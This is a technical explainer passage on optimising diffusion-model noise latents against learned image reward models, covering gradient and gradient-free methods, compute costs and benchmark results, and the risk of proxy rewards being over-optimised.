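# Optimising diffusion latents against a reward model at inference: compute, quality and reward hacking

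## What does it mean to optimise a latent at inference?

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces an image, a sound, a video or some other object by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Latent optimisation happens entirely at inference, the stage at which somebody uses the trained network. The user keeps the network's weights fixed, scores an output with a second function (the reward model), changes the noise or another array that feeds the output, generates again, and repeats until the score has risen. This can improve the output of an existing model, but it takes more computation. Because the reward model only approximates quality, the score can also rise without the picture getting any better.

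### From noise to an image

Training starts from clean data and spoils it. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the noisy version of a clean image x_0 as

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is white Gaussian noise, meaning independent standard normal values with no spatial pattern, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. By the last step, T, almost nothing of the image remains. The network learns to estimate ε from x_t. Anyone who has an estimate of the noise can subtract it and get an estimate of the clean image.

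Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws x_T, the initial noise, from a standard Gaussian distribution and works back to x_0. Each step adds up three terms:

x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) · (estimated clean image) + √(1 − α_(t−1) − σ_t²) · (estimated noise) + σ_t · (fresh noise)

The user can choose σ_t without retraining the network. One positive setting gives the original sampler, DDPM, which draws new noise at each step. Setting σ_t to zero removes the last term and gives DDIM, which is deterministic, so the initial latent x_T uniquely determines the image (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). Song and colleagues found that DDIM images made from the same x_T share their high-level features even when the number of steps differs. The initial noise therefore determines much of the image, which is why searching over it is worthwhile.

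Early diffusion models commonly used a thousand steps per image. DDIM made sampling 10 to 50 times faster. Later generators include flow-matching models, which move noise to data along a learned velocity field, usually without added randomness, and one-step models, which are distilled to generate an image in a single network pass. Compute for all of them is usually measured in function evaluations, each of which is one forward pass of the generative network.

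Most image generators also avoid working on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design in which an encoder compresses each image into a code, and the diffusion model learns to generate codes. A decoder then turns a finished code into pixels in one pass. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. This saves a lot of computation and loses little, because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that nobody can see.

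### The sampler as a function

A whole sampling run, including the decoder, can be written as one function, x = M(z), that maps noise z to a finished output x. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for both deterministic and stochastic samplers. For a deterministic sampler, z is x_T. A stochastic sampler also takes fresh noise at every step, so z contains 51 arrays for a 50-step run instead of one. Once those arrays are fixed, the stochastic sampler is as repeatable as the deterministic one.

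The optimisation problem is then short to state:

maximise r(M(z)) over z

Optimising a latent at inference means searching for a starting noise z that gives a high reward r(M(z)), where M is the diffusion sampler and r is the reward model. The search starts from an ordinary Gaussian draw of z, and the model's weights and the prompt stay fixed. Computing r(M(z)) takes one sampling run and one reward evaluation. If M and r are both differentiable, the chain rule shows how to change z to increase the reward; otherwise the optimiser has only the reward scores to work from. The optimised z is for one output only, and a new prompt requires a new search.

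Research on adversarial attacks shows that pushing pixels directly towards a higher score can satisfy a classifier with small changes that leave the picture looking the same. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, optimised the noise instead because they wanted visible, meaningful changes. This gives some protection, because the generator still produces the final image. But training exposes the generator only to white Gaussian noise at the start of a run, so nothing guarantees a sensible picture once the optimiser has pushed z far from such noise.

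The word "latent" is confusing in this literature because it has three meanings. Song and colleagues use it for everything from x_1 to x_T, which includes both the initial noise and the partly denoised states. Rombach and colleagues use it for the compressed, noise-free code of an image. They write this code as z, the letter Tang and colleagues use for the noise. In a latent diffusion model, all three arrays also have the same shape.

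The initial noise, a half-denoised state and the fully denoised latent behave differently under optimisation. The initial noise should look like white Gaussian noise, and simple statistical tests can show whether it still does. A half-denoised state should contain the mixture of signal and noise expected at its step. Changing the fully denoised latent bypasses the denoising network, leaving only the decoder between the optimiser and the pixels.

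### The usual rewards

Almost any function of an image can serve as r, including its brightness. In text-to-image work five learned scores come up again and again.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The model used in *CLIPScore* (2021) was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, without human ratings of the images. The Aesthetic Score uses a linear layer on top of CLIP's image vector to predict a rating from 1 to 10. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ratings used to train it came from AVA, a dataset of photographs, and Simulacra, a dataset of generated images. The Aesthetic Score doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive image scores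 well even if it doesn't match the prompt.

The other three scores come from pairwise choices. A person compares two images for the same prompt and picks one, and the developers then adjust the network to minimise

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no absolute meaning: an image that gets 0.8 is not "80% good".

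- **ImageReward.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, collected 136,892 comparisons from hired annotators, over 8,878 prompts that real users had written. They built the model on BLIP, another network pretrained on images and text.
- **PickScore.** Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, set up a public web application, logged which of two images its users preferred, and fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 such examples. Ties count as half a preference for each image.
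- **HPSv2.** Wu and colleagues paid 57 people for 798,090 choices among pictures from nine generators and some real photographs. They too fine-tuned a large CLIP model.

On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues measured how accurately these scores predict which image people prefer. PickScore reached 70.5% and human annotators 68.0%. The Aesthetic Score reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which earns that much because of ties. On the HPSv2 test set, Wu and colleagues measured 76.8% for the Aesthetic Score and 83.3% for HPSv2. The Aesthetic Score's results probably differ partly because of the image pairs. The HPSv2 test compares different generators, some much worse than others, and Wu and colleagues found that people agree more when the difference in quality is large. Latent optimisation has to rank images from one generator for one prompt, which looks harder, so the lower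 Pick-a-Pic figures are the safer guide.

All of the five scores except ImageReward are built on CLIP. A held-out reward is a second reward model that the experimenter uses only to verify an improvement. It gives weaker evidence if it shares a backbone with the target reward, the one the optimiser is raising. Wallace and colleagues optimised one CLIP model and evaluated with another. They acknowledged that the two models' training data overlapped but judged them independent enough.

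*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) describes a shift towards newer judges, large multimodal language models that score images without fine-tuning. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) still uses the older Pick-a-Pic data, fitting a personal reward to each of 631 users.

### When the score and the picture part ways

Reward hacking happens when the target reward rises but the quality it should measure does not, or even falls. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, using a picture of a car and a reward that adds up one colour channel over all the pixels and subtracts the other two. The optimiser first recoloured the car, then started on the background. If the user wants a red car, the first change is what they had in mind, but every later change spoils the picture while earning more reward. A plain red rectangle would score highest, but Eyring and colleagues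 kept the noise close to its normal distribution, and their run stopped well short of that.

This is harder to spot with a learned reward. Wallace and colleagues raised the Aesthetic Score of generated images and asked people to compare the results with the originals. The optimised images won 58% of comparisons and lost 31%. Against images made with ordinary guidance, which takes less compute, they won only 48% and lost 45%. The researchers suspected that the score is higher for images with vivid colour and strong contrast, which cruder methods can also produce, and noted that their method was more prone to warp the content.

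Drift is the movement of outputs away from what the unoptimised model would produce. It often occurs together with reward hacking, and Tang and colleagues call the combination "out-of-distribution reward hacking". But hacking can also occur with hardly any drift. For example, a well-made picture that ignores the prompt can score highly on aesthetics while looking like the model's normal work.

### Other ways to use a reward

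Latent optimisation competes with three other techniques that use the same reward models.

| Method | What changes | Cost per image | Reward gradient needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The network's weights, once, before use | One ordinary sampling run, after the cost of training | Yes for direct fine-tuning, no for reinforcement learning |
| Guidance during sampling | The direction of the denoising steps | One sampling run, plus a reward gradient at each guided step | Usually |
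| Best-of-N | Only the choice of which sample to keep | N sampling runs and N reward evaluations | No |
| Latent optimisation | The latent, at every iteration | One sampling run and one reward evaluation per iteration, plus a backward pass if there is a gradient | Only in gradient-based versions |

Fine-tuning takes the least compute for anyone who will generate many images under one fixed reward. But Tang and colleagues point out that every new reward needs another round of training, and that the training usually covers a limited set of prompts, so the gain may not carry over to other prompts.

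Guidance takes little more compute than normal sampling, but it has to score an image before it is finished. Standard reward models are designed for clean images, so guidance usually estimates the clean image from the current noisy state in one step and scores the estimate. Early in the run that estimate is poor. Xu and colleagues tracked the ImageReward of such estimates for one prompt over 40 denoising steps. Every candidate scored low up to about step 15, and the scores did not separate good candidates from bad ones until about step 30. Latent optimisation avoids the problem by scoring the finished image.

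The drawback is that it needs a full sampling run per iteration. Fifty iterations on a 50-step sampler take 2,500 function evaluations, not counting backward passes, compared with 50 on a one-step model. Memory is the other obstacle. Wallace and colleagues estimated that naively backpropagating through 50 steps of a leading model would need close to a terabyte.

Best-of-N draws N independent samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is the baseline that more complex methods have to beat, and it can work well with a good reward. Kirstain and colleagues generated candidates from different noises and slightly varied prompts. Human raters preferred the candidate with the highest PickScore to the plain model's output 71.4% of the time, and to the candidate with the highest Aesthetic Score 85.1% of the time. Since the second preference was stronger, selecting by Aesthetic Score alone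 may have done worse than not selecting at all. If so, a bad choice of reward can do harm even when the search only chooses among finished samples.

### A short history

Researchers had optimised the inputs of earlier generators, such as generative adversarial networks, before they tried it with diffusion. In March 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced DOODL (Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents), which they believed to be the first method to optimise diffusion latents directly. Others soon applied the idea to human motion, music and inverse problems, in which the task is to recover a scene from a degraded measurement. In 2024, two papers turned it into a general tool for raising rewards. Tang and colleagues introduced DNO, which also handles rewards without a gradient, and Eyring and colleagues introduced ReNO, which switched to one-step models. Eyring and colleagues report that ReNO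 takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey that Liu, Shao and colleagues revised in 2026, covers the wider range of methods that followed, including searches over noise guided by a verifier's score, samplers that run several trajectories and resample the promising ones, networks that supply a good starting noise directly, and a beam search for video. The survey still lists over-optimisation of the reward model as an open problem.

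## How does a reward gradient change the latent, step by step?

If the generator and the reward model are both differentiable, latent optimisation is gradient ascent on r(M(z)). One iteration runs as follows:

1. Run the sampler from the current z, with the prompt fixed, to get a clean latent x_0.
2. Decode x_0 into an image.
3. Score the image with the reward model.
4. Backpropagate, which means working backwards from the score to find how a small change to each number in z would alter it.
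5. Move z a short way in the direction that raises the score, and return to the first step.

Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule. Write J_t for the Jacobian of sampling step t, the matrix of derivatives of x_(t−1) with respect to x_t, and J_D for the Jacobian of the decoder. With a deterministic sampler, the gradient with respect to the initial noise is

∇_z r(M(z)) = J_Tᵀ · … · J_2ᵀ · J_1ᵀ · J_Dᵀ · ∇r(image)

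The product is easiest to read from the right. ∇r(image) gives the pixel changes that would raise the score fastest. J_Dᵀ converts these into changes to the clean latent. Each further factor carries the changes back through one sampling step, and the last gives the changes to the noise. The matrices would be too large to store, so software computes each matrix-vector product without building the matrix.

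### What has to stay in memory

The derivative of a network layer depends on the layer's input, so ordinary backpropagation stores the activations of every layer from every sampling step. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is why the estimate for 50 steps is nearly a terabyte.

Gradient checkpointing is the usual way to reduce the memory needed for backpropagation. The program stores only the states between steps, x_T to x_0, and recomputes the activations inside each step when the backward pass reaches it. The network runs forward twice per step instead of once, but only one step's activations have to be in memory at a time. With checkpointing, Tang and colleagues ran DNO through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1.5 using about 15 GB of memory for simple brightness rewards and about 20 GB for learned rewards.

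For DOODL, Wallace and colleagues proposed a sampler, EDICT, that can run backwards exactly. It keeps two copies of the latent. Each step updates the first copy with noise predicted from the second, updates the second with noise predicted from the new first, and then mixes the two slightly. Each operation has an exact inverse, so the program can reconstruct earlier states from the final pair instead of storing them. However, *DITTO* (2024), which applied latent optimisation to music, reports that DOODL's official code uses checkpointing instead of the inverse and makes four times as many network calls as standard backpropagation. Using the inverse would save more memory but raise the factor to six.

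DOODL also modifies the plain gradient step. It averages the reward over 16 crops of each image, clips every entry of the gradient, adds momentum and a little random noise, and rescales the latent to its original length. Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with ordinary one-step guidance by steering Stable Diffusion with classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft. DOODL reduced FID, a distance between generated and real images, by 3.2%, 5.3% and 0.4% relative to the unguided model, while one-step guidance increased it in all three cases.

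Other researchers have tried adjoint methods, which compute the gradient by solving a second differential equation. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) points out that these methods still need more memory than ordinary diffusion training, and argues that computing the gradient through only part of the chain is often enough.

### Optimising the noise of every step

Earlier methods mostly used a deterministic sampler and optimised only x_T. DNO uses a stochastic sampler and also optimises the fresh noise added at every step. This adds almost no computation to the backward pass, which already computes the gradient at x_(t−1). Because each step scales its noise by σ_t and adds it to x_(t−1), the gradient for that noise is σ_t times the gradient at x_(t−1).

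Tang and colleagues show that optimising the noise added at each step, as well as the initial latent, can't lower the highest attainable reward. This is because the deterministic sampler is a special case of the stochastic one, in which the noise added at each step is a fixed multiple of the network's noise estimate. In their experiments the reward also rose faster. But the argument compares unconstrained maxima, which may lie at noise that a Gaussian draw would practically never produce, so it is no reason to expect better pictures.

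A two-dimensional example makes the process visible. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to generate points uniformly on a ring with radius between 0.8 and 1.2. They then chose a bumpy reward:

r(x) = sin(4πx_1) + sin(4πx_2) − ((x_1 − 1)² − x_2²)/5

In one experiment, gradient ascent changed the noise that generates each point. Plots after 10, 50 and 100 steps show the points gradually moving from an even spread to the local maxima of the reward. Because each point climbs from where it starts, a poor starting draw can end on a low peak.

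The table below gives the image results with Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one A800 GPU. In these runs, DNO includes a penalty that keeps the noise close to Gaussian. AlignProp fine-tunes the model's weights by backpropagating the reward.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised model | 2 seconds | 5.367 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.754 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
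| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.202 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 minutes | 8.587 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.531 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| AlignProp | About 12 hours of training | 8.940 | 0.330 | Not reported |

DNO scored higher in three minutes than best-of-N did in ten, and in five minutes it came close to fine-tuning. However, every DNO score is on the same reward that the run was optimising. The table shows that gradients raise a score efficiently, but not how much of the increase a person would notice.

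The 50-step sampler takes up much of the time. With a fixed budget of one minute, Tang and colleagues raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.754 to 6.773 by cutting the sampler to 20 steps, which left time for more optimisation iterations.

### What the theorem guarantees

DNO comes with a proof that the reward rises. Let F(z) = r(M(z)), and assume that F is L-smooth:

‖∇F(z) − ∇F(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′

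The constant L limits how abruptly the slope can change. A step of plain gradient ascent replaces z with z + ℓ∇F(z), where ℓ is the step size. Theorem 1 of Tang and colleagues states that

E[reward after t+1 steps] ≥ E[reward after t steps] + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) · E‖∇F‖²

The averages run over random starting noise, and ∇F is the gradient at the noise reached after t steps.

The proof is short. Suppose z moves by a displacement d. A fraction s of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most L·s·‖d‖. Adding up the largest possible shortfall from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

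F(z + d) ≥ F(z) + ∇F(z)·d − (L/2)‖d‖²

Gradient ascent sets d = ℓ∇F(z), so

F(z + ℓ∇F(z)) ≥ F(z) + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2)‖∇F(z)‖²

The bracket equals ℓ(1 − ℓL/2), which is positive when ℓ is between 0 and 2/L. Averaging over the starting noise gives the theorem. The inequality also holds for each starting noise, so under these conditions no image's reward falls. The guaranteed gain is largest at ℓ = 1/L.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because nobody knows L for a real generator and reward model. The proof also doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser used in the image experiments, which adapts the step size for each number in the latent.

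A more serious limitation is that the proof doesn't depend on what r measures, so it guarantees that the proxy reward won't fall but doesn't guarantee anything about quality. In the ring example, Tang and colleagues replaced the bumpy reward with one that peaks at (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 steps the reward was higher, but every point had left the ring and was no longer a valid sample.

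The guaranteed improvement ends when ∇F is zero. This can happen at a peak of the reward, where changes to the noise no longer affect the output, or where the reward would increase only in a direction the generator can't move its output. For example, Tang and colleagues considered a model whose outputs all lie on a horizontal line, with height as the reward. No change to the noise can raise a point off the line, so the gradient is zero. A trained network doesn't always constrain its outputs this strictly, as the points that left the ring show.

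### Fifty steps or one

Multiplying fifty Jacobians can also make the gradient very large or very small. If each one lengthened the gradient by 10%, the result would be about 117 times as long, while shortening it by 10% each time would leave about half a percent of its length. Wallace and colleagues found that one-step guidance worked with a learning rate of 30, while DOODL needed 0.1. They attributed the difference partly to gradients growing over repeated passes through the network.

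ReNO removes the long product by using a one-step model, which leaves a single generator Jacobian between the decoder and the noise. Its update is

z ← z + η · ∇_z [K(z) + Σ_i λ_i r_i(M(z))]

where η is the learning rate, K is a penalty that keeps the noise at a typical length, and the λ_i are fixed weights on four rewards: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score. Eyring and colleagues run 50 iterations with momentum and a limit on the gradient's length, then return the highest-scoring image from the whole run, which need not be the last.

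They combined four rewards because each has different weaknesses. On SD-Turbo, a one-step model, optimising the CLIP score alone raised the accuracy of object colours from 0.55 to 0.66 but lowered the Aesthetic Score from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimising all four rewards together raised colour accuracy to 0.78 and the Aesthetic Score to 5.70. ImageReward alone raised colour accuracy to 0.77, so it probably accounts for most of the colour gain.

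The shorter chain also cuts a run from minutes to seconds. In a direct test with the CLIP score as the only reward, DOODL took 24 seconds per iteration and used 40 GB of memory, while ReNO took 0.2 seconds and used 10 GB. DOODL raised the CLIP score by 0.03 and ReNO raised it by 0.12. The time saving is clear, but the two methods ran on different generators, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter chain on quality.

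Eyring and colleagues reported results in 2024 on GenEval and the colour test from T2I-CompBench. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image matches the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. T2I-CompBench has 6,000 prompts that combine several objects and attributes, and its colour test uses a model that answers questions about the image.

| Generator | GenEval, plain | GenEval, with ReNO | Colour, plain | Colour, with ReNO |
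|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 | 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported |

For comparison, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 0.67 on GenEval and 0.81 on colour. These results are better evidence of real improvement than DNO's table, because the optimisation targeted neither benchmark. The gains were uneven, though. SD-Turbo's score for counting objects rose from 0.38 to 0.60, but its score for placing them correctly rose only from 0.07 to 0.12.

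Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also preferred the optimised images. SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77% of comparisons with plain SD-Turbo and more than 60% of those with SDXL, a larger model running 50 steps. HyperSDXL with ReNO won 54% against the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3. Eyring and colleagues warn that such studies can be noisy. They also found that generators of very different sizes had similar benchmark scores after optimisation, and suspected that the reward models had become the limiting factor.

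ReNO still helps newer generators. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.81 in 30 seconds. Best-of-N reached 0.79 in 15 seconds, so the gradient added little by comparison. The paper also describes a network trained to predict a good starting noise directly, which scored 0.75 in 0.3 seconds.

### Updating a half-denoised state

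A different way to save compute is to apply the reward gradient during a single sampling run. Guidance does this by changing x_t before the image is finished, usually with the help of a one-step estimate of the clean image. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) computes that estimate with Tweedie's formula:

estimated x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · estimated noise) / √α_t

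The program decodes this estimate, scores it and backpropagates to x_t, so the gradient passes through the denoising network only once. *PG-MAP* (2026) takes several such gradient steps at each selected denoising step, adjusting both the partly denoised latent and the representation of the prompt. By default, it selects only 40% of the denoising steps.

Tweedie's formula gives the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t. These images are nearly identical late in the run, but early on they may have different layouts, and their average is then a blur that the model would never generate. The reward of this blur can differ greatly from the average reward of the possible images.

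Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, worked out the resulting error for flow-matching models, with x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε and t running from 0 for data to 1 for noise. Guidance should ideally follow the gradient of the expected reward, V_t(x_t) = E[r(x_0) | x_t], and

∇V_t = ((1 − t)/t²) · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

In other words, x_t should move towards the features of the possible clean images that go together with a high reward. The one-step estimate gives the same expression with r replaced by its linear approximation around the average image. The estimate is exact for a linear reward. For other rewards, its error shrinks as the possible images become more alike, and it can be large when they fall into several distinct groups. When Kim tried single guided steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5, steps at high noise raised HPSv2 less than half as much as steps at low noise. This is a drawback because the early,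 high-noise steps settle the layout of the picture.

Kim's VaLoP takes one trial step to a less noisy state, estimates the reward there with a model trained on noisy latents, and carries the gradient back to x_t. HPSv2 and PickScore scores were highest when the trial step reduced the noise to 60–80% of its current level.

LiDAR, from Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, looks all the way to finished images and avoids backpropagation altogether. It first generates rough drafts for the prompt, typically 50 of them with a five-step sampler, and scores each one. The main sampling run then starts from new noise. At each guided step LiDAR adds this term to the model's own direction, up to a strength setting:

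Σ_i (w_i^r − w_i) · draft_i / σ_t²

Here σ_t is the noise level. The weight w_i measures how plausible it is, from distance alone, that the current state is a noisy version of draft i. The weight w_i^r also accounts for the draft's reward. Both sets of weights sum to one, so the term pulls the state towards drafts that score well and away from those that score badly. This works because Bayes' theorem turns an average over the images that could follow from x_t into a weighted average over images generated from the prompt alone. The same drafts can therefore be used at every step.

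Kim and colleagues compared LiDAR with two gradient methods, Universal Guidance and DATE, on GenEval prompts. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 100 steps and ImageReward as the target. Universal Guidance applies the one-step estimate described above, and DATE mainly adjusts the text embedding. Times are for four images.

| Method | ImageReward (target) | HPSv2 | GenEval | Seconds | Memory (GiB) |
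|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.236 | 0.355 | 58.4 | 28.2 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.267 | 0.438 | 32.9 | 24.7 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.276 | 0.478 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

Universal Guidance is a clear case of reward hacking because its target measure rose while the other two fell below the unguided model's. Kim and colleagues set its guidance strength to maximise ImageReward, which probably worsened the damage. LiDAR improved all three measures and used no extra memory. On the larger SDXL model, it matched DATE's best GenEval score 9.5 times faster.

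LiDAR's advantage is less clear over best-of-N, a simple baseline that keeps the best of N ordinary samples. The same paper reports an ImageReward of 0.414 for best-of-two. Producing four images that way would take about 14 seconds, roughly as long as LiDAR. The two methods combine well. With 16 samples, best-of-N scored 1.133 alone and 1.277 with LiDAR.

Another form of lookahead uses a flow map, a network that jumps from a partly denoised state straight to the end of its path. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) proves that, for Gaussian data and a linear reward, this is the best choice within a simple family of lookaheads. Learned reward models are far from linear, so the proof only weakly supports using flow maps with them.

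### When the reward has no gradient

Some rewards have no usable gradient, such as the size of an image file after JPEG compression or a score from a commercial service that returns only a number. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that DNO is an exception among gradient methods because it can also handle these rewards. Tang and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the missing gradient.

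**ZO-SGD** treats the generator and the reward as one black box. It perturbs the noise at random, generates an image for each perturbation, and uses the changes in score to estimate which direction raises the reward. It doesn't use the generator's gradient, even though that gradient is still available.

**Hybrid-1** keeps that gradient and estimates only the part for the reward, by adding random noise to the finished image and comparing the scores. But a reward model trained on clean images may give meaningless scores to noisy ones.

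**Hybrid-2** perturbs the latent noise instead, so that the reward model receives only images from the generator. If x is the current image and x_i is the image from the i-th perturbed noise, the estimate is

H = average over i of (r(x_i) − r(x)) · (x_i − x)

The estimate H points towards images that score higher than x and away from images that score lower. The program then treats H as if it were ∇r(image) and backpropagates it through the generator. For small perturbations, H is approximately μ²JJᵀ∇r, where μ is the size of the perturbation and J is the Jacobian of the whole generator. H is therefore the reward gradient weighted towards changes the generator can easily make. With enough perturbations, following H still increases the reward.

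Tang and colleagues gave each method roughly the same time per iteration, which allowed 16 perturbations for ZO-SGD, 8 for Hybrid-1 and 4 for Hybrid-2. They tested JPEG file size and the Aesthetic Score, treating the Aesthetic Score's gradient as unavailable. Hybrid-2 improved fastest and finished highest on both. ZO-SGD was the slowest, and Hybrid-1 did poorly on the Aesthetic Score. Optimising with the true gradient of the Aesthetic Score took far fewer iterations than with any of the estimates. Hybrid-2 also backpropagates through the generator, so it can't be used without access to the generator's weights.

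## How can the latent be improved without a gradient?

The reward often rules out gradient ascent. A multimodal language model that gives its score as text provides no gradient. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), a study of protein structure models, notes that most of the good scoring tools in biology don't provide one either. Some text diffusion models generate discrete tokens, which can't change by a small amount. Even when a gradient exists, computing it through a large model with a long sampler may take too much compute.

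Gradient-free methods need only forward passes and reward scores. Best-of-N is the simplest, but it doesn't use the rejected samples to guide later ones. Other methods are meant to get better results from the same number of samples, either by choosing new noise close to noise that scored well or by dropping weak images before they are finished.

### Searching near a good noise

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared best-of-N with two local searches. They call best-of-N "random search" and call the reward model a verifier. Their zero-order search works on the initial noise:

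1. Draw a random noise as the starting point, or pivot.
2. Draw N neighbours at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Run the whole sampler on each neighbour and score the images.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot, and return to the second step.

ZO-SGD, described above, combines all the scores into an estimated direction, whereas zero-order search moves to the best point it has tried. A search of k rounds with N neighbours per round takes k × N sampling runs. Ma and colleagues found that about four neighbours per round were enough. The distance to the neighbours matters more than their number, because short steps make slow progress, while long ones fit the verifier so closely that the images lose variety.

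Their other method, search over paths, works on partly denoised states. It starts with several noises and denoises them to a chosen level. It then adds several different draws of fresh noise to each state, denoises them slightly further than before, and keeps the best. Like guidance, it scores a one-step estimate of the finished picture. Progress is slow by design, since each round adds 0.78 units of noise and removes 0.81 with the default settings.

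Ma and colleagues also tested gradient ascent on the noise using ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted each gradient iteration as three times the compute of a forward run. Gradient ascent improved faster at first, but with more compute it had no significant advantage over zero-order search. This seems to conflict with DNO's large lead over best-of-N on the Aesthetic Score, but the difference in tasks probably explains it. On ImageNet, ordinary samples often show the requested class clearly, so a search can find good ones, whereas DNO reached aesthetic scores that ordinary samples rarely or never reach. Ma and colleagues expect gradients to help more with detailed objectives such as editing and inverse problems.

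### Which verifier to search with

The choice of verifier made more difference than the choice of search. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised the requested class. Individual images improved, but the set became less varied, and past a certain point its FID got worse. The classifier scores one image at a time, so it can't penalise a search for repeatedly choosing similar images. Both local searches reduced this problem because they stay close to their random starting points.

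The text-to-image experiments used FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow-matching model, and the 200 prompts in the DrawBench benchmark. The table below shows the results of random search with 2,880 function evaluations per prompt, enough to generate 96 images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which no search had used as a judge, graded the chosen images out of 100.

| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
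|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for a higher Aesthetic Score lowered the CLIP score, and vice versa. According to Ma and colleagues, this happens because the Aesthetic Score favours stylised images that stray from the prompt, while the CLIP score gives little weight to visual quality. The losses were only about 2 to 3%, and Gemini's grade still rose. Averaging each image's ranks across the scores gave the best grade.

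On T2I-CompBench, however, which mostly tests whether the picture matches the prompt, ImageReward alone beat the average in all six categories. Searching with the Aesthetic Score lowered the texture result from 0.629 to 0.583. A verifier has to suit the task, and adding an unsuitable one to an ensemble can make the ensemble worse.

Random search (best-of-N) also beat both local searches on every target in the DrawBench test, and Gemini graded its images higher for all four verifiers. Staying near the starting noise preserved variety on ImageNet, but it didn't produce better individual images on DrawBench. Anyone who wants one good image per prompt therefore has little reason to prefer these local searches to random search at this budget.

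### Weighting and resampling unfinished images

Particle methods also discard weak images early, but they aim at a specific probability distribution. If p(x) is the model's usual distribution of images for a prompt, the target is the tilted distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/a) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature a sets the strength of the tilt. When a is large, q is almost the same as p, and when a is small, the reward dominates. Equivalently, q is the distribution that maximises

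average reward − a · KL(q‖p)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q has moved from p. The method is therefore paid for reward and charged for drift.

One way to sample from q is to finish many images and pick among them with probability proportional to exp(r/a). This wastes most of the work if good images are rare. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, spread the selection over the run instead. Their method, Feynman-Kac steering, goes as follows:

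1. Start k sampling runs, called particles.
2. At a few chosen steps, estimate each particle's finished image and score it.
3. Turn the scores into weights, called potentials.
4. Draw k particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising particles get copied and weak ones tend to disappear.
5. Continue sampling with fresh noise, so that the copies diverge.

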